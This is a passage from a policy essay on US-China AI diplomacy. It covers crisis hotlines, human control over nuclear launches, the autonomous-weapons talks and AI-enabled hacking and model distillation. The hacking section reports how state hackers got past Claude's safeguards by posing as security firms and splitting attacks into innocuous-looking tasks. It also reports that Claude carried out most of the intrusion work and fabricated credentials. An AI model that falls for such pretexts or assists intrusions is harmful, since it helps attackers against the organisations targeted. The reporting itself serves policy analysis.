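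The defence line did not exist at the time of the 2001 case, but Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered then too. The defence line was available in 2023, and American officials thought they had set it up for this sort of event. China's defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for talks.

Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for the pattern. Many Chinese officials see crisis lines as seat belts for speeding drivers, because the lines make it safer for the United States to operate near China and these officials would prefer it to stay away. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassuring call would waste. Lower officials also can't speak to a foreign government until the top leadership has chosen a response, which may take days.

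Beijing typically prefers private, bilateral messages when it is worried about escalation, an expert named Zhao observes in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024). The 2020 call fits this pattern, since Chinese leaders feared an attack and wanted to know American intentions. In the other five episodes, they seem to have been more concerned with expressing anger or resisting pressure than with avoiding imminent war.

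The Soviet Union had a strong reason to answer in most crises, because a misunderstanding could have led to nuclear war. At sea, the US and Soviet navies both risked losing ships and sailors, and their officers could discuss the problem as professionals without asking either side to withdraw. China has been militarily weaker than the United States and has often valued secrecy more than reassurance.

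A channel for AI incidents would avoid some of these problems because it would not make American patrols near China safer, and a Chinese company is as capable of losing control of an AI agent as an American one. President Xi has warned of "technological loss of control", and China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But if an American agent damaged Chinese computers during a dispute over Taiwan, the same political reasons for silence would apply. The record of crisis calls also consists mainly of Americans calling China, so it is weak evidence about whether Beijing would send a warning.

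### Whether a voluntary channel is only symbolic

Critics can reasonably say that a channel without obligations changes nothing. Either government could already send a warning through its embassy, and a new channel wouldn't stop it from hiding an accident. The crisis lines with China went unused in several of the situations they were meant for. An unreliable channel could even do harm if officials wait for a message instead of investigating for themselves. *Call me maybe* also notes that there is little evidence that hotlines work, because nobody can observe how a crisis would have gone without one.

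Supporters reply that obligations would make the channel harder to agree on without making it much more reliable. Nobody could force a government to report an accident that only it knew about. The Moscow hotline did not oblige anyone to reply either, and leaders used it because they wanted to. For a similar reason, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the wider dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, with delegations that include senior officials and experts (*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

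The reply is convincing about enforcement, but it doesn't justify leaving the procedures unspecified. An embassy cable may reach a diplomat who doesn't know what a sandbox is, while a working channel would connect people who know what to ask and whom to alert. The two governments have agreed to create such a channel but haven't yet shown that it exists. Critics are right to call it symbolic until the governments name the offices involved and start using it.

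Regular use may do more than a legal duty to make a crisis channel reliable. Elmgren and Koh want the US and China to exchange routine information between emergencies. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would also agree on definitions and review incidents afterwards. They model it partly on a 1998 US-China maritime agreement. Officials were meeting twice a year under that agreement to discuss incidents at sea and in the air (The Washington Times, 2020). But political disputes can disrupt even regular meetings, as when China cancelled several military dialogues after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

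A text-based line could help when Chinese officials can't speak without permission. Freeman and McFarland cite a proposal by Christian Ruhl, an expert on global risks, for a system that lets the receiver confirm receipt of a message without formally replying. A duty officer in Beijing could then acknowledge a warning about the escaped agent within minutes, while the leadership decided what to do. Confirming receipt would be a very small obligation, and the two governments could test the system every day.

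## Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Some military uses of AI are much more open to agreement than others. The United States and China have both said publicly that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for twelve years without agreeing on a binding rule. They have hardly tried to limit AI that analyses intelligence, suggests targets or helps plan operations, though armed forces may value these uses most.

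### Human control over nuclear launches

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House account, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese account contained nearly the same sentence. Both accounts also included a call for prudence in developing military AI.

The affirmation covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither state signed anything, though some summaries describe it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command. AI could still search satellite data for missile launches, estimate how long a president has to respond, or recommend a response. American policy at the time was broader. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision.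 Britain and France made similar commitments that year, but Russia did not.

A human decision is only as good as the information behind it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would not begin with so few and reported a false alarm. An officer who had learned to trust a usually reliable AI system might not have questioned the warning.

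No foreign inspector could confirm that either country is keeping the 2024 promise, because launch systems are among a state's most closely held secrets. The promise may hold anyway, since neither government has much reason to break it. Leaders guard their authority over nuclear weapons, and a machine that launched by mistake would probably get their own country destroyed. In the game described earlier, the payoff for cheating (T) would be lower than the payoff for complying (R), so the promise would need no enforcement.

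The exception is a state that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they can order retaliation. An automatic system might deter such an attack. Suppose that a surprise attack and a mistaken launch would be equally disastrous. Let *a* be the yearly chance of an attack that automation would deter and human-controlled forces would not, and *f* the yearly chance that the automatic system launches by mistake. Automation then makes the state safer only if:

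a > f

Suppose *f* is 1 in 10,000. A state with missile submarines hidden at sea can retaliate even after losing its capital, so *a* might be only 1 in 100,000, and automation would make the state less safe. For a state with a few vulnerable missiles, *a* might be 1 in 1,000, and the state would be tempted to automate.

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Once the leadership activated it, the system looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and got no answer, it passed the authority to launch to a small crew in a bunker. The designers considered a fully automatic version, but the Soviet Union kept the crew. Even a government that badly feared a surprise attack was therefore reluctant to let a machine make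 the launch decision.

Forces that can survive a first strike probably protect the promise of human control over nuclear weapons better than any wording could. The US Defense Department has reported for several years that China is working towards being able to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before any enemy warhead lands. Launching on warning would leave Chinese leaders only minutes to decide and make them more dependent on automated warnings, even if a person still gave the order.

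The promise has not led to support for wider rules. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved two resolutions on the risks of military AI, one about nuclear command. The United States and Russia opposed them, as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A state can oppose a UN process and still keep people in charge of its own weapons, but the votes suggest that neither government wants outsiders to define what human control requires.

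### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 appears to extend the idea of human control to conventional war. Treasury Secretary Bessent's wording varied when he described it in a television interview the next day. According to AsiaOne, he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI. He also said SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

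The version that requires human involvement in any military decision would bar a drone from independently choosing and attacking even a single lorry. The version that covers only major operations would allow this as long as nobody considers the attack major.

Bessent did not explain what counts as involvement either. A person might choose each target, approve a target the machine has chosen, or only watch and be able to stop the attack. A general who releases a thousand autonomous drones with a single order has also, in a sense, been involved. Automatic defences are another open question. Since around 1980, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without further orders, because a crew may have only seconds to react.

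Both governments included the 2024 sentence in their accounts, but China does not appear to have published a matching text for the Shenzhen understanding. The understanding is at least compatible with China's other statements. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) called for restraint in developing AI weapons and said that military AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable". None of this commits China to requiring a human decision before each attack.

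Bessent argued that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the race for AI supremacy would not affect it. His claim is plausible under the loosest interpretation of the understanding, since neither army wants a machine to start a war on its own. It is much less plausible under the strictest, because an army that waits for human approval of every shot may lose to one that does not. An agreed text defining "major" and "involved" would clarify which interpretation the two presidents meant.

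### AI that recommends targets

A human decision can also be very brief. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools to help analysts.

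Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, even by +972's account, because a person authorised each attack, though this may have made little difference to the people on the list. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, also distinguishes systems that help people identify targets from weapons that attack without further approval.

The United States uses AI in this way too. An August briefing by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) cited a Bloomberg report from March that the American military was relying on AI to speed up its operations against Iran. Armed forces also use such software to sort drone footage, plan supply routes and predict when engines will fail. These tasks overlap so much with civilian work that any limit on the software would fall in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, where states can't tolerate the inspections that a limit would require.

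States have instead written general principles. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, asks governments to test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. An early draft called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage from the final version. The declaration is voluntary, and each state judges its own compliance.

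A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague in 2023, where the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration of 20 principles. The United States and China both declined to sign. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine.

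In Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, a commentator named Jin says the two countries declined because each feared that its rival would ignore the rules, with no way to verify compliance, and because both thought the principles too general to address concrete dangers. The first reason is a little odd, since the declaration was not binding. Both governments may simply have seen no benefit in accepting even a mild constraint on a technology they were adopting quickly.

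### Autonomous weapons in recent wars

Some weapons have chosen their own targets for decades. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it. Few people objected, because a radar is a military object that can be identified by its signal. AI lets weapons look for targets that are harder to recognise, such as a lorry or a person.

The best-known early case comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces of the Tripoli government had used drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, against retreating troops a year earlier. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that any drone had done so or had killed anybody.

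Most of the newer evidence is from Ukraine, where radio jamming has given both armies a strong reason to automate. An operator usually steers an attack drone by video, and jamming often cuts the link just before the drone reaches its target. With terminal guidance, the operator marks the target on the screen and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. In a March 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation of this kind raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. If so, each hit now takes one or two drones instead of five to ten.

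A person still picks the target in these attacks. Ukrainian military intelligence claimed in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, using an Nvidia computer module. The claim comes from Russia's enemy and does not show how often the drone worked as intended. Still, moving from drones that follow a vehicle marked by a person to drones that find one on their own mainly requires better software, and both sides would benefit from doing so.

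These wars have made agreement harder in at least one respect. Autonomous weapons were still a future possibility when governments began talks on them in 2014, but the talks now cover software that helps Ukraine and Russia hold their front lines.

### Talks that any state can block

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. States adopted it in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. The convention sets out general terms, and each of its protocols covers one kind of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party formally objects.

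Consensus is far more demanding than the two-thirds votes that approve technical standards. Even if each of the 128 parties had only a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, a proposal would pass only 28% of the time (0.99 to the power of 128). The rule's one major benefit is that any result has at least the grudging acceptance of the states with the most powerful armies.

The talks have moved very slowly. The United States, Japan and others blocked progress towards binding rules at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, according to The Japan Times (2021). Two years later, the meeting lost more than a day when Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. The parties then told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging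 its nature", which let the experts draft the contents of an agreement without settling whether it would be binding.

The group's Dutch chair produced a "rolling text" and revised it after each session. In September 2025, 42 states called it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 had done so by September 2026, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On the last morning of the final session, three diplomats told the Reuters journalist Le Poidevin that American and Russian opposition might prevent agreement. The group adopted its report by consensus later that day, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken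 the text.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with this work. Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference ended early in the morning on Saturday 21 November, after a night of negotiation.

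The parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to the legal news site Jurist. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a statement from the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, calling the outcome "a significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026).

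Both descriptions are fair. The group's task has grown from listing the elements of an instrument to drafting one, and the deadline is fairly close. But the main dispute was over the instrument's legal form, which the parties will have to settle by consensus in 2028 or later, when the same states can block agreement again.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up more than three-quarters of its members. Stop Killer Robots also counts 130 supporters worldwide, presumably including UN members outside the convention. About 70 states are ready to negotiate from the existing text. Of the three figures, this is probably the best guide to which states would negotiate a protocol.

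The United States wanted five more years of talks and a non-binding result. According to Edwards's summary of a working paper of 4 November, it argued that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons and that states could update voluntary rules more quickly than a treaty as technology changes. It also argued that a treaty would create separate legal regimes, since only the states that ratified it would be bound. It added that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians.

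The last argument is reasonable for some weapons. A missile that can recognise a tank may be less likely to hit a bus than one that flies to a set of coordinates. But the argument does not apply to every proposed ban. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't adequately understand, predict or control. A country could accept both prohibitions and still keep missiles that target tanks.

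Russia also maintains that existing law is sufficient, and says the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Edwards and The Express Tribune both list Israel, a leading producer of such weapons, among the opponents of a binding treaty. Israel has long argued that existing law governs these weapons. India also opposes a binding treaty. Turkey, which exports armed drones, told the expert group in September that the group's work should not even be a step towards a binding instrument, according to another United Nations transcript.

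China's position is the most ambiguous. It supports a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and wants states to agree first on a definition of the weapons. In a 2022 working paper, it suggested prohibiting only "unacceptable" systems, which it defined as weapons that are lethal, operate without any human intervention, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features, so the ban would barely constrain China. The proposal also lets China appear more cooperative than the United States, and because the United States and Russia object to a binding instrument, China does not have to show how much it would accept.

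The UN General Assembly can decide by majority vote, and the treaty's supporters win easily there. The first resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023, and another passed by 166 to 3 a year later. In November 2025 the assembly's disarmament committee approved a third by 156 to 5. It called on the convention's parties to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Russia voted against all three. The United States supported the first two but opposed the third, after Trump had returned to office. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes show that few governments are willing to oppose a treaty publicly.

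### Why inspectors can't see autonomy

If a treaty required a person to approve each attack, an army could pass an inspection and then change its drones' software. An inspector might examine a drone's camera, computer, explosive charge and radio, and see in a demonstration that it waits until someone presses "approve" on the operator's screen. That evening, the army could install an update that lets the drone attack without approval if it loses its radio link.

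The inspector would have to tell apart two settings of the same drone, which looks identical in both. This is harder than telling apart the civilian and military uses of most dual-use technology. Reading the code would help only if the inspector could be sure that the army used the same code in battle. It would also reveal how the drone recognises its targets, which an enemy could use to disguise its vehicles. Turkey insisted in its statement to the expert group that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data.

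Watching the drone in use would not settle the matter either. If a drone hit a tank after jamming had cut its link, the wreckage would look the same whether the software had chosen the tank or an operator had marked it ten seconds earlier.

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. Each weapon would keep a tamper-proof record of who approved an attack and what they saw at the time. The state would hold the records, publish only a digital fingerprint of each, and show the full record to investigators if someone alleged a violation. The fingerprint would prove that nobody had altered the record since. The method would protect most secrets, but it couldn't prove that an army had recorded every attack, and states would be reluctant to open their records during a war.

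Other rules would be easier to check because they concern things outsiders can see. The ICRC has suggested limits on the kinds of target, the area and duration of an attack, and the use of these weapons where civilians are present. If an army broke a ban on sending autonomous weapons into cities, the attack would leave evidence, though investigators might still disagree about whether the weapon was autonomous.

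### Four earlier weapons bans

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examine past attempts to ban or limit weapons. They argue that success depends on how desirable and feasible a ban is. A ban is more desirable when people see the weapon as horrible and it has little military value. It is more feasible when states can draw a clear line, comply with it, and gain some confidence that others are complying. A ban is also easier to achieve when only a few states need to consent.

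The 1899 ban on dropping weapons from balloons failed because states saw military value in aerial bombing. At a peace conference in The Hague, states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". The American delegate William Crozier had the ban limited to five years. He argued that balloons could not yet bomb accurately, but that later aircraft might strike so precisely that they would shorten battles and spare lives. The American working paper of 2026 makes a similar case for autonomy in weapons. States renewed the ban in 1907, but by then France, Germany and Russia no longer wanted to be part of it. An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, and aerial bombing became routine in the First World War.

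The history of chemical weapons shows that a clear ban can matter more than inspections. An 1899 declaration banned shells designed solely to spread poisonous gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres and argued that it had complied because it had fired no shells. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned all use of gas in war. It had no inspectors, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind, yet the main armies in Europe did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. Each side expected the other to retaliate, and gas was of limited use against soldiers with masks. Italy did use gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, where the victims could not retaliate in kind.

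The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added inspections and required states to destroy their stocks. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in 2023. Syria joined in 2013, but international investigators later found that it had kept using chemical weapons. The record is good for a treaty covering a cheap weapon that many countries can make, but its inspectors look for physical substances, and that method would not detect a software setting that lets a weapon operate autonomously.

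The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the closest precedent in form, because states negotiated it by consensus within the CCW. It bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but allows lasers for measuring distance or guiding bombs. China, the United States and Russia all accepted the ban, even though a Chinese company was already marketing a portable blinding laser and the United States was developing similar devices. The ban was a fairly small sacrifice for them because an army that can shoot soldiers gains little by blinding them.

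Landmines were more useful, and the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could agree only on modest restrictions in 1996. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate outside the convention. They met in Oslo in September 1997, under a rule that let two-thirds outvote the rest, and agreed on a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in under three weeks. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and stayed out when it did not get one. Russia, China, India and Israel never joined either.

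| Ban | Military value | Line between legal and illegal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Low, but rising fast | Wide, covering all new methods | Major powers abandoned it |
| Use of gas, 1925 | Limited against prepared troops | Clear | Mostly held where the enemy could retaliate |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Clear purpose, other lasers allowed | All major powers accept it |
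| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Moderate | Clear | Most states joined, major military powers did not |

A complete ban on autonomous weapons looks most like the balloon case, because their military value is growing quickly and states do not agree on where automatic guidance ends and autonomy begins. A narrow ban on weapons that their own commanders can't predict has better prospects. Few armies need such weapons, so the ban could resemble the laser protocol. Weapons that hunt people would be harder to ban. The idea horrifies many, but infantry are a common target in Ukraine, and an army short of soldiers may come to depend on drones that attack them autonomously.

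### A treaty without the major powers

If talks in the CCW fail again, supporters of a treaty can negotiate one outside the convention, as states did for landmines. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risks, urged states to use every means "both within and beyond" the convention, according to Edwards.

The landmine treaty offers some encouragement to supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its members have destroyed over 55 million mines, and legal trade has nearly stopped. The treaty also made mines less acceptable to states outside it, and the United States used very few after 1991. It is unclear how much the treaty contributed to American restraint, since the United States had suspended exports in 1992, five years before the signing.

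A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could do real good among states other than the great powers. Most countries will buy such weapons rather than invent them, so a ban on purchases would shrink the market for exporters like Turkey and Israel. Militias would then have fewer weapons to steal or copy. States could also write a stronger text if they did not need Russia's approval.

Opponents reply that the countries that matter most, the United States, Russia, China and Israel, would stay out of the treaty and go on developing the weapons, which might put members at a disadvantage. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the landmine treaty for this reason between December 2025 and February 2026. They had decided after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine that they needed mines. Autonomous drones are probably more valuable than mines to a small country facing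 a large army, so the same countries would be unlikely to join a treaty on autonomous weapons.

A separate treaty might also make the CCW talks less useful. Once the states that most want a treaty had one, they would have less reason to keep pressing the United States and Russia, which could then settle for weak voluntary principles. But the threat of a treaty outside the CCW may be the best leverage its supporters have before 2028.

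On balance, opponents of a treaty are right that one without the United States, Russia and China would hardly affect the weapons those countries build to use against one another. But most states are not preparing for that kind of war, and many of the civilians at risk live in countries where the fighting involves militias and imported weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could be worth having for those civilians even if no major power signed it.

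## Hacking, theft of models and misuse by criminals

The United States and China both want to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI to shut down hospitals or make biological weapons. But they also hack each other's computers to gather intelligence, and neither has offered to stop. These aims conflict because an AI agent that finds flaws in software is as useful to a spy as to a blackmailer. A government may therefore be reluctant to suppress, or even discuss, AI agents that it wants to use itself.

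### State hackers with AI assistants

In September 2025 the American company Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its AI model, Claude, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms and by splitting each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

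People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours scanning a network, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, and the human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Claude also made things up, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check what it told them.

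Anthropic called the group Chinese and state-sponsored but did not publish its evidence. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking methods, refers more cautiously to a "likely China nexus".

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking group, apparently tied to Russian state espionage, that used AI to automate its work. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system. Its AI agents also checked whether security products could recognise its malicious programs, and rewrote any that were caught. Attackers used to need substantial work to replace tools that defenders had identified, and AI greatly reduces that work.

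These cases are weak evidence of which governments use AI most for hacking. Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models, and an American company is unlikely to publish a report on American spies.

### Training one model on another's answers

The main dispute over theft is about distillation, which means training a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They then used 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation can't reproduce all of a teacher's abilities, but the developer pays for each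 difficult answer only once.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. They object when competitors do it without permission. In February 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had accused seven Chinese companies of further campaigns, and it published totals for five of them:

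| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million |

Anthropic also found that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers to train its own models. One customer, who probably had links to China's armed forces, was analysing surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu, so Moonshot had shown sensitive Chinese data to an American company.

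The US government took up the companies' complaint in April with a memo from the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their AI strategy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies thought China's leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. Associated Press (2026) quotes them as saying it happened "likely with Chinese government awareness".

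China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a common and neutral technique, says American companies have distilled Chinese models, and threatens "resolute countermeasures" if Washington uses the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations and smears", as Stan (2026) reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Researchers at Fudan University see the April memo as part of a new round of technology controls.

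The charge of double standards has some merit, since artists, authors and publishers are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. The comparison with American distillation of Chinese models is less convincing. DeepSeek, for example, published R1 under a licence that explicitly allows distillation, while Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

It is also unclear how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, but two people familiar with the developers said engineering, data and model design mattered too. Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it competes with Chinese developers and supports export controls.

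American companies can defend themselves without an agreement by hiding a model's detailed reasoning or checking customers' identities. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories. But by late November, tighter blocks and the new chip rules were delaying Chinese releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

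The United States and China may have room for a narrow deal. When US Commerce Department officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments. The two governments could start with the stolen credit cards and passwords behind many of the fake accounts, since using these is a crime in both countries.

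### Why it is hard to punish a hacker's government

Anthropic could identify the companies behind the distillation because they were using its service. Some account details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The victim of an ordinary hack sees much less, so investigators compare the attackers' code, servers, working hours and targets with those in earlier cases, but a careful attacker can fake most of these clues.

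Governments are often slow to accuse each other of hacking. In early 2021 hackers broke into tens of thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group in March, but the US government and its allies did so only in July. China denied it. The best evidence may come from spying on the hackers, and a government that publishes this evidence risks losing its source.

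Even when investigators find the hackers, they may not know who employs them. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group gathered material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence and scouted foreign governments' networks, but it concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China. If the United States had complained, China could have replied that the hackers were criminals robbing Chinese companies.

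AI weakens another clue, the sophistication of an attack, because a lone criminal can now run an operation that used to require a skilled team. Suppose a country suffers 25 sophisticated attacks a year, 20 by foreign states and five by criminals, so the chance that a state is behind any one of them is 80%. If AI lets criminals carry out 60 such attacks, the chance falls to 25% (20 out of 80). Some hackers also run their AI tools with access codes stolen from legitimate customers, so the activity appears to come from those customers.

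This weakens any promise of restraint. In the repeated game described earlier, suppose that in each round the victim has a chance *a* of identifying a cheat with enough confidence to end the deal. The promise holds only if:

a ≥ (1 − d) × (T − R) / (d × (R − P))

With the same payoffs as before (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.8), *a* has to be at least 25% for complying to be worth as much as cheating. If it is only 10%, cheating is worth about 19 in total and complying 15. The victim could punish on weaker evidence, but it would then sometimes punish a state that had complied.

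### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking to give its companies a competitive advantage, according to the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015). The agreement covered trade secrets and other confidential business information, but not spying for military or political purposes, which both governments wanted to continue.

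The two sides also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with cybercrime and to investigate attacks launched from their own territory. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review progress, and a hotline would be set up for disputes over these requests. The agreement did not provide for inspections or penalties.

Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply by the following summer. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups it thought were working in China or for Chinese state interests. It counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its promise (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016).

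But the decline had started more than a year before the agreement. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) suggests several causes. Security companies had exposed Chinese hacking units in 2013, and American prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers in May 2014. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private ends. MIT Technology Review reports that some Obama officials credited the criminal charges. An analysis in Lawfare argues that American exposure of the hackers helped Xi by showing him what his military units were doing without permission.

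The timing gives some support to another explanation, the threat of sanctions. NDTV reported that the steepest fall came in the summer of 2015, shortly before the agreement. That August, the press reported that Washington was preparing sanctions, and nine days before the summit Obama called the alleged thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. Xi may have restrained his hackers to protect the visit, in which case the pressure mattered more than the agreement's text. Some of the fall may also reflect better concealment. FireEye could see only part of the world's networks, and it still found 13 groups breaking into American, European and Japanese companies after the agreement.

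The restraint did not last. The two governments reaffirmed the promise in October 2017, but in November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was well outside its terms. The next month, American prosecutors charged two men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to hack technology companies and their customers. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less goodwill to lose by breaking the promise.

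The agreement did not forbid other hacking, which never stopped. In August 2026, for example, the NSA and the FBI warned about a China-linked group that was targeting military and critical infrastructure (NSA, 2026).

The 2015 wording would be hard to apply to AI. If a government stole the weights of a frontier model, it could say it wanted them for defence, even if its companies later benefited. Distillation is even less clear, because lawyers can dispute whether a model's answers are the developer's intellectual property and whether a government that tacitly encourages distillation "knowingly supports" it.

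### Keeping weapons from terrorists under Resolution 1540

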